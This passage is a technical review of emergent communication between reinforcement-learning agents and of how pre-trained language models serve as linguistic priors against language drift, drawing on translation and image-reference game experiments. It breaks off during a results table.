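# Pre-trained language models as linguistic priors for communication between reinforcement-learning agents

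## Learning to communicate from reward, and what a language model adds

Emergent communication is a message system that software agents develop during training because it helps them earn reward. The agents start with no vocabulary or grammar, only meaningless symbols, and any meaning the symbols acquire comes from the task. Work on this with neural networks increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, and Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues reviewed 181 publications on the subject in *Emergent Language* (2024). They name communication with people, as well as between agents, as a basic goal of the field. However, agents left to themselves mostly develop codes that people and separately trained agents cannot understand. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) describes this failure as common even where the agents communicate well among themselves.

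One remedy is to use a language model, a neural network trained on human text to predict the next word. A language prior is knowledge of human language that enters the agents' training through a pre-trained model or its outputs. What this prior can add depends on which aspects of communication reward alone does not determine.

### Agents, observations and messages

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network, is called its policy. Often the agent cannot see everything that matters to its choice, which is called partial observability. A single agent can then only remember and guess, but several agents who each see a different part can share useful information. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with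 Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there is more than one of them and none can see everything relevant.

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with a message channel. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one step as follows. The world is in a state s, and each agent i receives a private observation oᵢ, which depends on the state but doesn't fully reveal it. From this observation and its memory hᵢ, the agent computes a message, mᵢ = fᵢ(oᵢ, hᵢ). It combines the messages it receives from other agents into a summary cᵢ, for instance by averaging them, and draws an action aᵢ from its policy πᵢ(oᵢ, cᵢ). The agents' combined actions, **a**, move the world to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, **a**) and produce a single reward R(s,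 **a**), which all the agents share. Training searches for the policies and message functions that maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards weighted slightly less.

The message appears in neither the transition function P nor the reward function R, so it can affect reward only by changing what another agent does. Two message systems that lead to the same actions therefore yield the same reward, however different they look to a human reader. This causes most of the problems with learned codes.

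Researchers usually study the problem in a simple case called the referential game, which goes back to the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker sees a target, such as a picture, and sends a message. A listener receives the message along with several candidates and must pick out the target. Both earn the reward if the listener chooses correctly. The agents don't have to move around or make a long sequence of decisions.

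### Learning which message to send

A neural network normally learns by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. Discrete symbols make this difficult because the speaker either sends a symbol or doesn't, so there is no small change in the symbol whose effect could be measured.

Policy gradient methods get round the obstacle by trial and error. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, is the one that Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, derive for messages. If J is the expected reward and π(m | s) the probability that the speaker sends message m in situation s, then the direction in which to move the speaker's weights is

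∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(m | s) ].

The speaker tries a message, observes the reward R that follows, and becomes more likely to send that message in that situation if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. Suppose a speaker has four symbols, each with a probability of 25%, and tries one that earns a reward of 1. With softmax, the standard way to convert network outputs into probabilities, and a step size of 1, a single update raises that symbol's probability to about 48% and lowers each of the others to about 17%. Real step sizes are far smaller, but this is how a symbol that first earned a reward by chance becomes a convention.

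Learning to communicate is hardest at the start. As Foerster and colleagues explain, a useful message brings no reward until the listener interprets it correctly, and if the listener gets it wrong, the speaker learns not to send it again. While the listener is still guessing at random, every symbol earns the same reward on average, so the updates cancel out. Small chance differences in the starting weights and the first few rounds of play break the tie.

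Backpropagation can train the speaker if the messages are continuous, that is, lists of real numbers. During training, the designer connects the speaker's output directly to the listener's input, so the listener's error flows back through the message into the speaker's weights. The error shows how to change each number in the message, which is much richer feedback than a single reward for the whole message. Foerster and colleagues introduced a method of this kind that adds noise to the channel during training and converts each number to 0 or 1 afterwards. (Their discrete alternative used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible message, rather than a policy gradient.) Many later systems keep the real-valued vectors. These can work very well for the task, but Chen and colleagues note that they are hard to interpret, verify or reuse with other agents.

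A compromise, the Gumbel-softmax trick, replaces the discrete choice of a symbol with a smooth, noisy approximation that gradients can pass through. In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) found that almost every study they surveyed used either Gumbel-softmax or REINFORCE.

### Twenty-four perfect codes

In a referential game with four objects (a ball, a cup, a key and a shoe) and four symbols (A to D), a perfect code gives each object its own symbol. The ball can have any of the four symbols, the cup any of the remaining three, and so on, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 perfect codes. All of them earn full reward, and which one successful training reaches depends on the random start.

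When the speaker from one trained pair is matched with the listener from another, the listener may hold any of the 24 codes, whichever one the speaker uses. In 9 of these cases the listener identifies no objects correctly, in 8 it identifies one, in 6 it identifies two, and in 1 it identifies all four. (It can't get exactly three right, because the fourth would then be right too.) The average is one object in four, the same as guessing. This assumes that all codes are equally likely, which is reasonable as long as nothing distinguishes one symbol from another.

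Cope (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, draws the same conclusion for trained networks: strangers should not be expected to cooperate unless they happen to have learned the same code. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) reports this difficulty in a toy setting where the speaker had only ten actions. More training does not help, because in self-play, where agents learn by playing with copies of themselves or with each other, extra practice only reinforces the code a pair already has.

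Separately trained agents can settle on the same code only if something makes it better than the rest, but that something need not be language. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) relies on messages that differ in cost and meanings that differ in frequency. If A is the lowest-cost symbol and the ball is the most common object, using A for "ball" earns the most reward. With four different costs and four different frequencies, one code beats the other 23, and separately trained agents can each find it. Cope instead reshuffled the symbols in every episode so that agents could not store a fixed code in their weights, and this also improved communication between agents that had not trained together. Neither method aims to make the messages resemble English.

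A language prior favours a code that people already use. If the words "ball", "cup", "key" and "shoe" replace A to D, and the speaker starts from a model that gives "ball" a high probability when it sees a ball, the English code is the most likely one before the first reward, and early successes make it more likely still. Suppose, for illustration, that a pair with this start ends on the English code nine times in ten and on a random one of the 24 codes otherwise. Two strangers will both use the English code 81% of the time and score one in four on average in the remaining cases, for a total of about 86%, compared with 25% without the prior. A person who reads English would score about 92%.

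A model trained only on text, however, has learned that "ball" and "cup" are both ordinary English nouns, which gives it no basis for preferring "ball" over "cup" as the name for the round object. Its prior would rule out gibberish but none of the 24 codes. Singling out one code requires grounding, which means tying messages to what the agents perceive or to human descriptions of it. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats grounding more broadly, as the use of any outside source of meaning, including natural language.

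### What training from scratch has produced

Training from scratch uses no human-language data or language model. The early results were discouraging. Kottur and colleagues built a question-and-answer game around 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw the object. The other knew which two attributes it had to report, and had to ask for them over two rounds. All the pairs of agents reached perfect scores on the training objects. With 64 symbols per agent, however, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. On objects held back from training, the agents got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time. Cutting the vocabularies to 3 question symbols and 12 answer symbols raised this to 38.5%. A compositional code, in which each symbol has its own meaning and the meanings combine, appeared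 only after the researchers cut the answer symbols to four and wiped the answering agent's memory between rounds. Success on new objects then reached 74.4%.

In human languages, common words tend to be short. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the reverse when they trained a speaker to name 1,000 inputs, some far more frequent than others, in messages of up to 30 symbols. The speaker used long messages throughout, and the longest ones for the most frequent inputs. Long messages are easier for the listener to tell apart, and training did not penalize length. When a length penalty was added, the code began to follow the human pattern.

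Bailey and colleagues report that compositional languages have emerged many times since these two papers, given suitable pressure. They consider a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings clearly necessary. Resetting the listener from time to time also helps, perhaps because the speaker then has to keep its language easy to learn. The languages are still far less complex than natural ones, and most of the interesting recent experiments used models with fewer than 6 million parameters. A compositional language is also not necessarily readable. In the best code that Kottur and colleagues obtained, the symbol 1 always stood for blue when the question was about colour, but the symbol 4 could have stood for blue just as well.

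*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies communication in a foraging game. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid, and each sees only the three-by-three block around itself. The grid holds two items with different scores. Each agent knows the score of only one item, and to win, both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. They cannot see each other. At every step, an agent may send one of four symbols, which its partner receives at the next step. Each agent learns separately, with its own weights, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much one update can change the policy.

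Pairs trained together succeeded in 98.7% of games, but the same agents succeeded in only 6.5% when each was paired with a copy of itself. Each agent had learned to read its partner's code but not its own. This is expected from the counting argument, because when both agents speak, they have to settle on two codes, one for each direction. The four-object game has 24 × 24 = 576 perfect arrangements, and both agents use the same code in only 24 of them.

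Two changes fixed this. An agent whose training included games against a copy of itself later won 96.8% of such games. When three agents trained in rotating pairs, they won 94.4% of these games even without that practice. An agent with two partners and no label identifying the speaker does best if both partners use the same code.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues conclude that their agents' languages have five properties of human language. The evidence is uneven:

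- Interchangeability, the ability to understand what one sends, rests on the success rates just given, and it depends on the training regime.
- Arbitrariness means that the link between symbol and meaning is a matter of convention. Any code learned from scratch without costs on its symbols should have this property, so it is not much of an achievement.
- Displacement is reference to things out of view. In a second game the agents had to collect two items in the order of their appearance and could exchange messages only when they stood next to each other. Agents from a group of three succeeded 97.5% of the time, and simple classifiers could recover from the messages, at better than chance, where and when an item had appeared. Training took about a billion steps to begin to converge.
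- Cultural transmission showed up in a ring of 15 agents who trained only with their neighbours and with themselves. Success and similarity of language fell off gradually with distance around the ring, where one might have expected a sudden collapse.
- Compositionality is the weakest case. The measure is topographic similarity, the degree to which similar meanings get similar messages, and the highest value came from a population of two, where the researchers themselves suspect that the agents had merely adapted to a fixed partner.

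The messages do carry information. In games where both items had high scores, so that neither agent could tell much from its own, success was 85% with messages and 40% without. But the classifiers that decoded the messages were trained on 3,500 recorded message sequences labeled with the right answers. Without that data, a person would see strings of digits from 0 to 3. Even a code shared by three or fifteen agents is only one of many possible codes, and nothing would lead a second group with a different random start to learn the same one.

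### Where a language model can enter, and what can go wrong

Chen and colleagues describe pre-trained language models as a way to introduce linguistic priors and so make coordination more structured and interpretable. The model can be used in four ways. Its weights can serve as the agents' initial weights, which training on reward then adjusts. It can stay frozen and supply sentences, with the speaker learning from reward which to choose. Its sentences can be converted into vectors, and training can pull the agents' own message vectors towards them. Or it can write the messages, or the rules for exchanging them, instead of leaving the agents to discover these.

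All four start the agents nearer to human language than a random start would. The agents may not stay there, because the reward depends only on the listener's choice, not on whether the messages follow ordinary usage. The movement of messages away from human usage is called language drift. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguish three kinds of drift in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*.

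Structural drift affects grammar and fluency, as when a speaker that began with "the ball is red" ends up sending "ball ball red the". Semantic drift affects literal meaning. The sentence is still good English, but "cup" has come to mean the key, so anyone who takes the word literally will pick the wrong object. Pragmatic drift affects how the listener interprets the message. Suppose two pictures both show a red ball, one on a table and one on the floor. The speaker sends "there is a red ball", which is grammatical and true of both, but its training partner has learned that this sentence always means the one on the floor. A human listener can only guess. Checking the messages only for grammar and truth would not reveal this drift. Lazaridou and colleagues use the gap between the two listeners' scores as a rough measure of it.

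## Translation games played by pre-trained translators

Measuring how far messages have drifted from English requires knowing what each message would have been in good English. Most games have no such standard, because many different sentences would serve equally well. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used a translation game to solve this. The speaker translates a French sentence into English, and the listener translates the English into German. Each French sentence comes with a human-written version in both other languages, so the researchers could score every message at every stage of training.

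### A game with English in the middle

Lee and colleagues pre-trained both agents as ordinary translators on translated TED talks. Each agent is a one-layer recurrent network with 256 units, which is small by later standards. The game uses Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages. In the game, the agents train on only the French and German captions, while the English captions are used for scoring.

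In each round, the speaker reads a French caption and produces an English message word by word. The listener then computes how probable the correct German caption is, given that message, and learns by ordinary supervised training to make it more probable. The speaker's reward is the same quantity:

R = log p(German caption | English message).

This reward gives partial credit, since a message that doubles the probability of the correct German translation raises the reward by about 0.69 even if the listener's best guess is still wrong. The speaker learns from the reward with REINFORCE, the trial-and-error method described earlier. The messages are in English only because of the speaker's starting weights.

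The speaker had no incentive to stop, so it repeated the same word and its messages grew very long. Lee and colleagues therefore capped each message at the length of the French sentence.

They scored both languages with BLEU, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many of the words and short word sequences in a translation also occur in the human version, and penalises translations that are too short. A falling score for the English messages indicates drift, and a rising score for the German indicates success at the game.

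### What reward did to the English

Before the game, the English messages scored 27.18 and the German at the end of the chain scored 16.30. Training only the listener raised the German score to 22.37 and left the English score unchanged, since the speaker's weights did not change. Training both agents raised the German score about 2 points further, to 24.51, but lowered the English score by about 15 points, to 12.38.

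In one example, the speaker was given a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. It sent "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated the last word several times. The listener had learned to interpret such garbled messages, and its German was nearly right: an older man in a black shirt looks at the table.

In one trained pair, the speaker used "punk" to mean a child in 15 of the 35 development sentences whose English version contains "child". The training data contain no such use, so the pair must have created it during the game. The repeated words are an example of structural drift, and "punk" is an example of semantic drift.

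### What a language model repaired, and what it missed

Lee and colleagues tried two additions to the speaker's reward. The first was the log-probability of the message under a separate English language model, which is high for sentences that look like normal English. The second was an image-retrieval model's score for how well the message matches the photograph that the caption describes. The agents never see the photograph. The retrieval model learned from English captions written by people, so its score is also a source of information about human language.

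The table gives the average BLEU of three runs for each combination.

| Text used to train the language model | English, no images | English, with images | German, no images | German, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 12.38 | 14.20 | 24.51 | 26.23 |
| WikiText103 (encyclopedia articles) | 21.63 | 23.65 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
| MS COCO (photo captions) | 25.05 | 26.24 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
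| Flickr30k (photo captions) | 24.85 | 25.99 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

The language model recovered 9 to 13 of the 15 lost points. It worked best when its training text resembled the captions in the game, and adding encyclopedia articles to the captions made it slightly worse. The German also improved, even though an extra constraint on the speaker could easily have reduced its reward. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints confine the messages to a smaller and more stable space. For comparison, a network of the same size that they trained to translate French directly into German scored 30.73.

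The language model helped the speaker with function words but not with content words. Lee and colleagues measured how often the speaker produced the words used in human English translations. With the language model, the rate rose from 22% to 55% for "to" and from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the". It barely changed for nouns (38% to 39%) and verbs (17% to 18%), and it fell for adjectives (32% to 21%). The message about the old man became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is almost grammatical but has lost the colour of the jacket.

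Adding the images raised the figures to 43% for nouns, 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives, and the output again described the jacket as black. Lee and colleagues found some word substitutions like "punk" with the language model alone, though fewer than before, and none when the images were included.

Images give a real but small benefit of between 1 and 2 BLEU points in English, about the size of the variation between runs of the same condition. Lee and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, but their test compared sentences from one run per condition, so it does not account for variation between training runs. Better evidence for the benefit is that images helped in all five rows of the table.

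With the MS COCO language model and images, the English scored 26.24, slightly below where it started, while the German scored 27.86, more than 5 points above the result with an unchanged speaker. The messages had become much more useful to this listener without coming any closer to the human English. Some of this gain may come from a harmless preference for wordings that are easy to translate, and some from pragmatic drift, where a normal-looking sentence has a special meaning for the trained partner. Testing the messages on an English–German translator from outside the game could have distinguished these explanations, but Lee and colleagues scored only the pairs that had trained together.

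### Sending a word and still getting a gradient

One possible reason the English decayed is that REINFORCE gives the speaker only a single number for a whole message. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeated the game with a much more informative signal, the straight-through Gumbel-softmax trick.

At each position in the message, the speaker's network gives every word a probability p. The method adds a random number g to the logarithm of each probability, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and computes

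y = softmax((log p + g) / τ).

The speaker sends the word with the largest value of y. Because of a property of the Gumbel distribution, it sends each word with exactly that word's original probability. The temperature τ controls how evenly y is spread over the words but does not affect which word is sent.

Suppose the speaker gives "dog" 60%, "cat" 30% and "car" 10%, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.4 and −0.3. With τ = 1, y is 34% for "dog", 62% for "cat" and 4% for "car", so the speaker sends "cat". With τ = 0.5, the speaker would still send "cat", but y would give it 77%.

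The listener receives the plain word "cat", written as the list (0, 1, 0). Backpropagation through the listener shows how its error would change if each of those three entries changed a little, including the entries for the two words that the speaker did not send. The straight-through method then ignores the all-or-nothing choice of a word and passes the gradient on as if the speaker had sent y instead:

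∂L/∂θ ≈ (∂L/∂w) · (∂y/∂θ),

where L is the listener's error, w is the word sent and θ stands for the speaker's weights. The speaker can thus learn from one round that "dog" would have been better, even though it said "cat". With REINFORCE it would learn only that "cat" did badly.

The gradient is an approximation, because the listener never received y. The method also requires access to the listener's internal workings during training, so it can't be used to train with a human partner, who can supply a reward but not a gradient.

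The better signal did not stop the English from deteriorating. In Lu and colleagues' version, the BLEU score for German rose from 15.68 to 27.11, while the score for English fell from 29.39 to 14.5. With a cap on message length, the English score fell only to 23.41. Readers also noticed the difference. When Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of English sentences, the raters preferred the pre-trained speaker's English to the drifted English in 75% of comparisons when they could see the French original, and in 84% when they could not.

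The translation game became a standard test of methods for preventing drift. Lu and colleagues' method, seeded iterated learning, alternates between playing the game and an imitation phase, in which an earlier copy of the speaker briefly learns from sentences produced by the game-trained copy. It scored 28.29 for German while English held at 29.4. However, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, could not reproduce the benefit with six-layer transformers, despite extensive tuning and correspondence with the original researchers. In their experiments, the method did worse than plain REINFORCE on both languages.

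Noukhovitch and colleagues did reproduce the drift, but in milder form. REINFORCE lowered the English score from 36.3 after pre-training to 29.6. The English improved at first, probably because the speaker was adapting from talks to captions, and deteriorated only later. Their remedy, which periodically moves the agents' weights back towards the pre-trained ones, kept the English score at 36.3. Its German score was 32.9, compared with 33.2 for REINFORCE and 30.8 for an unchanged speaker.

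### From translating in a game to translating better

These experiments aim to protect the English that the agents use to communicate. In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) instead tested whether playing a communication game makes a model a better translator afterwards. They were interested in languages such as Nepali and Sinhala, which have few human translations to learn from.

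Downey and colleagues started with mBART, a model that learned to restore damaged sentences in 25 languages. It has an encoder, which turns text into vectors, and a decoder, which turns vectors into text. Back-translation is the usual way to turn it into a translator without human translations. The model translates an English sentence into Nepali, however badly, and then trains on recovering the original English from its own Nepali. It does the same in the other direction. This can work surprisingly well, but it uses only text. Downey and colleagues reasoned that if an English message and a Nepali message both have to lead a listener to the same photograph, the model should learn to represent them similarly.

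The decoder acts as the speaker and the encoder as the listener. Before the game, both receive 2,048 steps of supervised training with English captions. The speaker learns to describe photographs, and the listener learns to pick the right one of eight from a human caption. There are no captions in the other languages. The game then proceeds as follows:

1. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, converts the target photograph into a single list of numbers, the image embedding. A small added network expands this into 32 vectors, because mBART's decoder expects a sequence like the one it would get from a sentence.
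2. The decoder writes a message of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A tag, chosen at random for each photograph, tells it whether to write in English or in the other language. A filter blocks tokens that are rare in the chosen language.
3. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax method selects each token, with τ = 1.
4. The encoder reads the message, and another small network condenses the result into one vector.
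5. The listener compares this vector with the embeddings of 16 photographs, the target and 15 distractors. Each photograph's score is 1 divided by its squared distance from the message vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The selection loss is minus the logarithm of the target's probability.
6. A KL penalty is added to the loss. At each token, it measures how far the speaker's probabilities are from those of a frozen language model that Downey and colleagues made from mBART's decoder.

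For example, if the squared distance is 0.25 for the target and 1 for each distractor, the scores are 4 and 1. The target then gets a probability of 57%, and the loss is 0.56. A listener that guessed at random would give the target a probability of 6.25%, for a loss of 2.77.

The full loss is the selection loss plus λ times the KL penalty, with λ set to 0.125 here. Later experiments show that the strength of such penalties matters a great deal. The frozen model receives the text of the message but not the photograph, so, like Lee and colleagues' language-model term, it can keep a Nepali message close to plausible Nepali but can't ensure that the message matches the photograph. The captioning stage connects English to photographs, but for Nepali the model being trained has only whatever links between the two languages it picked up in pre-training and in 2,048 steps of back-translation before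 captioning.

After 2,048 steps of the game, the model does more back-translation to prepare for its final test. It does 8,192 steps of back-translation in total, the same as the comparison model that never played.

Downey and colleagues also built a text-to-image version of the game, in which the speaker receives a human-written English caption, converted into vectors by mBART's encoder, instead of the photograph. The listener still chooses among photographs. When the tag calls for Nepali, the speaker is in effect translating the caption, and the listener's choice tests the translation. They wanted the game to resemble the final task, where the decoder always works from the encoder's vectors, because vectors derived from a photograph may be very different. In this version, all the back-translation comes after the game.

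### A 15% gain that rests on one run

Downey and colleagues trained every model three times and reported the best run. The table shows BLEU averaged over both directions of translation, with the best run first and the mean of all three runs in brackets. The means were calculated from the individual scores in their appendix.

| Language paired with English | Back-translation only | Image-to-image game | Text-to-image game |
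|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14.90 (14.69) | 15.30 (14.52) | 15.58 (10.37) |
| German | 22.39 (22.32) | 21.93 (21.80) | 22.42 (22.14) |
| Nepali | 3.60 (3.44) | 3.43 (3.29) | 4.14 (1.42) |
| Sinhala | 2.95 (2.88) | 0.04 (0.03) | 3.02 (1.95) |

The text-to-image game improved translation in all four languages when measured by the best run, by 15% for Nepali, 5% for Chinese, 2% for Sinhala and 0.1% for German. The Nepali gain is only about half a BLEU point because the starting score was very low. The output of a translator that scores 4 BLEU shares few phrases with the human translation.

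On average, however, back-translation alone did better than both games in every language. In the text-to-image game, two of the three Nepali runs collapsed to 0.1 or less, as did one run each for Chinese and Sinhala. None of the runs with back-translation alone collapsed.

Reporting the best run can be justified, because someone who only wants a good translator can use a validation set to identify and discard collapsed ones. But a single surviving Nepali run is very weak evidence that the game helps. The Chinese result is more convincing, because both surviving runs (15.43 and 15.58) beat all three runs without the game. The surviving German and Sinhala runs scored about the same as their comparison runs.

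Downey and colleagues also repeated the experiment with photographs encoded by CLIP, a newer network trained on pictures and their captions. The best Nepali run in the text-to-image game scored 1.62, less than half the score without any game, although one would expect CLIP to help.

The image-to-image game failed completely on Sinhala in all three runs. Downey and colleagues suspect the cause was the mismatch between photograph vectors and sentence vectors, which had led them to build the text version. This may be part of the reason, but the same mismatch did little harm to Nepali, and one of the three Sinhala runs recovered to 2.82 with CLIP. The failure looks more like unstable training than a fixed obstacle, and Downey and colleagues list variability between runs among the study's limitations.

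Even the Chinese gain is hard to credit to communication alone. The models that played the game had also learned from captioned photographs, and their back-translation used half the comparison model's learning rate. The experiment did not include a model with the captioning stage but no game, so it did not separate these effects.

The experiment establishes a fairly modest result about transfer. A model can train on a game about photographs and still translate afterward, at least in the runs that don't collapse. In the Chinese case, its translation of news commentary improved slightly, even though news commentary is very different from photo captions.

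The experiment barely tests coordination. The speaker and its joint listener are two halves of one model that learn together, and neither is ever paired with an unfamiliar partner. The scores measure the translations the model produces after the game and further back-translation, not the messages it sent during the game, so they don't show whether a Nepali speaker would have understood those messages.

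### Later versions of the method

Downey and colleagues place their experiment in a wider family they call emergent communication fine-tuning, in which a second model has to use the first model's natural-language output for some task. The first model can start from a picture or a text, and the second can choose among candidates or reconstruct the original.

Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, tested a text-only reconstruction game. Their model, NLLB, already translates among some 200 languages. It translated an English sentence into a language such as Wolof and then back into English, and the reward was the overlap between the final English and the original. The training used no human translations into Wolof. The smaller of two models improved at translating from English into all six languages tested, by 0.9 to 4.5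 points on chrF++, a measure similar to BLEU that also counts matching characters. On average, the method did about as well as ordinary back-translation.

As in Lee and colleagues' game, the reward does not directly score the intermediate sentences, which serve as the messages. Yet they became more fluent in five of the six languages, as judged by separate language models. One likely reason is that the training, as Attia and Fikri describe it, acts on the return translation, and the outward translation changes because it shares the same weights. This leaves less room for a private code than rewarding a speaker for whatever its partner understands. They also used a KL penalty and a low learning rate. The method still failed when they replaced the overlap measure with BLEURT, a neural network trained to judge translations, as the reward kept rising while the translations became much worse.

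*Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (Dutta and Dukkipati, 2025) used newer models in the picture game and far more distractors, so the listener had to find the target among 1,250 photographs. When Qwen-VL, a model trained on images and text, was the speaker, playing the game raised the BLEU score of its captions from 27.8 to 29.0 without additional human captions.

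Dutta and Dukkipati also tested a lighter speaker built from GPT-2, an early language model. Its captions scored 31.2 on their BLEU measure when the listener contained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. When they substituted one with 355 million, the score dropped to 0.6 and the captions became gibberish. The listener still ranked the right photograph among its top ten out of 1,250 in 80% of games. The two agents had developed a private code even though both started from models of human language.

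The number of photographs also mattered. With 15 photographs instead of 1,250, the caption score fell from 31.2 to 3.4, because the speaker had learned to name little more than colours, which was often enough to single out the target. Downey and colleagues' listener chose among only 16, so their speaker may not have needed to name much more than colours either.

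## An image-guessing game with a frozen captioning model

A caption can be true and grammatical without helping anyone find the picture it describes. "Jenny is wearing a hat" is useless if Jenny wears a hat in every picture the listener can see. People usually write captions after looking at a single picture, so a model trained on captions learns how to describe a picture in English, but not which true sentence a particular listener needs.

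Lazaridou and colleagues built their 2020 experiment on this distinction. Their speaker learns how to say something from captions and what to say from reward. They assumed that nobody has collected examples of people playing the game, so the speaker has to learn everything specific to the game from reward.

### Two pictures and one sentence

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 simple synthetic images of two children, Jenny and Mike. Each image has about six human-written captions. In the referential game, both agents see two of these pictures, a target and a distractor. They receive a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and −1 if it doesn't, and random guessing is right half the time. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for 1,000 difficult pairs, in which the two pictures look alike.

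Lazaridou and colleagues first measured how much a better choice of caption could help. People who read a randomly chosen human caption of the target picture identified it in 81% of difficult pairs. When someone who had seen both pictures chose the most helpful caption, readers identified the target in 97%. Each figure is based on only 50 rounds, but the gap is large, and it comes entirely from the choice of caption.

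The agents are small by today's standards. In each, a pre-trained image-recognition network turns a picture into a vector, and a one-layer recurrent network with 512 units writes or reads the message. The listener turns the message into a vector and picks the picture whose vector has the higher dot product with it. The dot product is large when two vectors point in similar directions.

The game used two kinds of listener. A joint listener learned alongside the speaker, from the messages the speaker sent. The fixed listener was trained beforehand on human captions, and its weights were then frozen. These captions were chosen by a simple rule that favored captions sharing few words with those of the distractor. In the main experiment, all the speakers trained with joint listeners, and the fixed listener was used only to test them.

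### Captions, reward, or both

The speaker that learns from reward alone has 100 meaningless symbols and sends ten of them per message. Its loss for a message m is

L(reward) = −R · Σᵢ log p(mᵢ | m₁ … mᵢ₋₁, t, d),

where R is the reward, t the target and d the distractor. This is REINFORCE again, written as a loss. The captioning model has a vocabulary of 2,685 English words and learns from a human caption c:

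L(caption) = −Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁, t).

The two formulas are nearly the same. Training makes sentences that people wrote more likely under the captioner, while it makes the reward-trained speaker's own messages more likely when they worked and less likely when they failed. The captioner's formula doesn't include the distractor because the people who wrote the captions never saw one.

The simplest way to combine the two is reward fine-tuning. The speaker first trains as a captioner, and the reward loss then updates the same weights. The speaker still sees only the target, because the captioner has no input for a second picture. It can therefore learn to mention the kinds of detail that tend to set pictures apart, but it can't adapt a message to the particular distractor the listener sees. In one version, Lazaridou and colleagues added a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, using the original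 captioner as the reference model.

Multi-task training combines both losses, L = L(reward) + λ · L(caption), with λ set to 0.1 or 1. Here too, training on the reward changes the weights that produce the English text.

### Choosing among twenty captions

The paper's new method keeps the two kinds of learning in separate weights. The captioner trains on captions and is then frozen. For each target it samples 20 captions, and a small added network, the reranker, chooses one to send. Only the reranker learns from reward. Since it receives both pictures, it can take the distractor into account, which the captioner cannot do. Its search is also much easier because it chooses among 20 captions per round instead of 2,685 words at every position in the message.

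Lazaridou and colleagues tried two designs. The product of experts chooses caption s with probability

π(s | t, d) ∝ q(s | t, d) · p(s | t)^λ.

Here p is the captioner's probability for the caption, rescaled so that the probabilities of the 20 samples add up to 1, and q is a learned score for how well the caption suits this pair of pictures. With λ = 0, p has no effect, and the captioner only supplies the samples.

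The noisy channel design instead uses

π(s | t, d) ∝ q(t | s, d) · p(s | t),

where q is now the probability that a listener who reads s will pick the target. The reranker computes it much as the listener does, by comparing the caption with each picture separately. In effect the speaker carries its own model of a listener. Psychologists and linguists have long described human speakers in this way, in what they call the rational speech act framework, but there the imagined listener is usually given in advance. Here the speaker has to learn it from reward.

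Suppose both pictures show Jenny and Mike at a campsite. Jenny holds a pie only in the target, which also has a small shape in a tree that may be an owl. The captioner offers three captions. For the product of experts, assume learned scores of 0, 1 and 2, which softmax turns into probabilities.

| Candidate caption | Captioner's probability | Listener would pick target | Noisy channel | Product of experts, λ = 0 | Product of experts, λ = 1 |
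|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenny and Mike are camping | 50% | 50% | 35% | 9% | 21% |
| Jenny is holding a pie | 40% | 90% | 51% | 24% | 47% |
| An owl is in the tree | 10% | 95% | 13% | 67% | 32% |

The captioner alone would rank the camping caption first, which doesn't help identify the image. The noisy channel ranks the pie caption first. Without the captioner's probability, the product of experts ranks the owl caption first. That caption would be the clearest clue if the image contains an owl, but the captioner gives it a low probability, which suggests there may not be one. Setting λ to 1 puts the pie caption back in first place.

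If the speaker sends the pie caption and the listener guesses correctly, REINFORCE raises the reranker's score for that caption with these pictures. The captioner's weights don't change. The reranker treats a caption as an unordered collection of words, so it gives "the bear is chasing Jenny" and "Jenny is chasing the bear" the same score, and only the probabilities the captioner assigns them can differ.

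### What people understood

Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgments for each speaker. The table shows how often each kind of listener found the target.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | – | 50% |
| Captioning, most probable words | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captioning, best of 20 samples | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 82% | 63% | 62% |
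| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% |
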